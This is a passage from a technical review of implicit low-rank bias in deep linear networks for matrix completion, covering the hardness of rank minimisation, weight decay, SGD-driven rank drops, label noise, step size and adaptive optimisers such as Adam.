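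The greedy algorithm would also avoid the trap here, because the top eigenvector of −G at zero is roughly proportional to (1, 0.2, 1) and a column that starts with positive entries keeps them positive. No such argument covers later rounds in general. The conditional theorem for those rounds requires only that each stopping point be a local minimiser among matrices of its rank. If a round stops at a poor local minimiser, the algorithm raises the rank even though a matrix of the current rank would fit, and the final rank may be too high.

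Refining the algorithm is unlikely to remove every such failure, because finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits given entries is NP-hard in general. No polynomial-time algorithm can always succeed unless P = NP. Wang and Jacot prove that, for depth 3 or more and a small enough penalty, the penalised loss always has a local minimum that leads to a lowest-rank fit as the penalty vanishes. The difficulty is reaching that minimum rather than one of higher rank.

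Rank minimisation is hard in the worst case, so reliable recovery from random entries of an incoherent matrix is still possible. This hardness also doesn't strictly rule out gradient flow finding the lowest rank as the initialisation scale α → 0, because training time has no bound in that limit. But it makes a general proof with polynomial training time very unlikely.

### Weight decay can lower the rank

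Weight decay adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The cheapest way for L layers to produce a given matrix is to share each singular value equally, so that every layer has the singular value σ^(1/L). The penalty on the weights therefore amounts to a penalty on the product of

λL·Σₖ σₖ^(2/L)

This is a Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L. The quasi-norm therefore correctly describes the effect of explicit weight decay, although it failed as a guess for the implicit bias. At depth 2 it is the nuclear norm. At depth 3 and above the penalty is not convex, and the penalised loss can have local minima of several different ranks.

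Weight decay also reverses the behaviour of small singular values. If a layer's singular value s feels a pull p, it follows

ds/dt = s^(L−1)·p − 2λs

At depth 2 the right-hand side is s(p − 2λ), so any direction with a pull above 2λ grows, however small s is. At depth 3 it is s(sp − 2λ), so the direction shrinks whenever s is below 2λ/p. With λ = 0.1 and a pull of 1, this threshold is s = 0.2, which corresponds to 0.2³ = 0.008 in the product of the layers. Zero is then a local minimum rather than a saddle. If λ is fixed and α goes to zero, a deep network never starts learning, so greedy learning requires λ to be very small as well.

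With this threshold, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random part of the data at each step, can lower the rank during training. Wang and Jacot sample one observed entry per step. If by chance every entry sampled over a long stretch comes from the same r rows of the matrix, weight decay shrinks the parts of the last layer that produce the other rows, and the product becomes approximately rank r. Small singular values then stay below the threshold, so the rank does not rise again.

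Their theorem shows that, for small enough λ and step size η, SGD from any starting point eventually enters a region around the local minima of rank r or less and never leaves. In the greedy account the rank only goes up, so these downward jumps don't occur. Without weight decay, the jumps would stop once the network fits the data, because every sampled gradient is then zero.

The wait for a jump may be enormous. For a square matrix, the proof shows that the probability of a jump within T steps is at least (r/d)^T, where T is of order 1/(λη) up to logarithms. With d = 2, r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this lower bound is about 10⁻¹⁵ at T = 50. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, T is about 50,000 and the bound is meaningless in practice. Actual jumps can come much sooner. With λ = 0.1, η = 0.2, depth 3 and ε = 0.25, one occurred after about 2,000 steps.

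Wang and Jacot copied that network at different times and trained the copies with the smaller values to fit the data closely. The copies ended at rank 2 if they were made before the jump, and recovered the missing entry if they were made after it. For ε = 0.1, none of five depth-3 networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five depth-4 networks did.

Random sampling takes the network to the lower rank, and the jumps do not simply lead to a lower penalised loss. For ε = 0.1 at depth 3, the sum of σ^(2/3) is 4.7 for the rank-1 completion but only 2.0 for the rank-2 completion with the missing entry set to zero. Weight decay alone would therefore favour rank 2 here, and the corresponding sum is smaller for rank 1 only from depth 7 on.

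Under SGD with weight decay, the region for rank 1 is also absorbing, so if training runs long enough, the network's rank eventually falls below that of any target of rank 2 or more. The experiments all use a target of rank 1, so they do not test this. The theorem also assumes sampling with replacement, whereas training commonly goes through the data in a shuffled order, which limits how long it can keep missing the same rows.

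### Noise, step size and adaptive optimisers

Without weight decay, SGD seems to keep the greedy order. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives a separate stochastic equation for each singular value, assuming balanced and aligned layers. The noise along a direction peaks before the network has fully learned that direction, then fades to zero. In a depth-6 network, SGD learned the target's five singular values in decreasing order, as gradient descent does, but took longer to learn each one. The experiment used new random inputs at every step, which effectively revealed the whole target, so it does not test recovery from few measurements.

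Noise can matter more when the starting weights are too large. The evidence is from diagonal networks, which correspond to commuting measurements and have sparsity in place of low rank. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) finds that adding random errors to the training labels early on leads to sparser solutions, as a smaller initialisation would. Too much of this label noise slows training or prevents convergence. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves that, from a large start, SGD with label noise recovers a d-dimensional vector with k non-zero entries from about k·log d samples, up to logarithmic factors, while plain gradient descent needs a number proportional to d. The proof requires a very small step size η and a number of steps of order 1/η². These results do not establish whether label noise has the same effect in general matrix factorisation.

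Finite steps change the result more predictably, at least in diagonal networks. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove that gradient descent at any depth of 2 or more ends where gradient flow would end from a slightly different starting point. Their bound on this shift in starting point is proportional to the largest step size and grows as α shrinks, so a tiny initialisation alone does not make large steps harmless. They extend the analysis to SGD. The steps must still be small enough for the proof of convergence, but not exponentially small as in an earlier result for gradient descent.

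Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. This could weaken the low-rank bias, because small weights would no longer be slowed by their small gradients. *FlowAdam* (Singh and Sheel, 2026) compares Adam with a hybrid that sometimes switches to gradient flow with clipped gradients. On three matrix completion problems, using factors with five more columns than the true rank, the hybrid's error on hidden entries was 10 to 22% lower than Adam's. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the adaptive step, did worse than Adam on all three.

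These results are weak evidence about gradient flow. The hybrid's loss included a small penalty on the weights, and when Singh and Sheel gave Adam the same penalty on the middle-sized problem, the hybrid's advantage fell from 14% to 4%. Held-out error alone does not show whether Adam's solutions had higher rank. The earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues points the other way, since their depth-6 network still learned in six distinct stages with the adaptive optimiser RMSProp.
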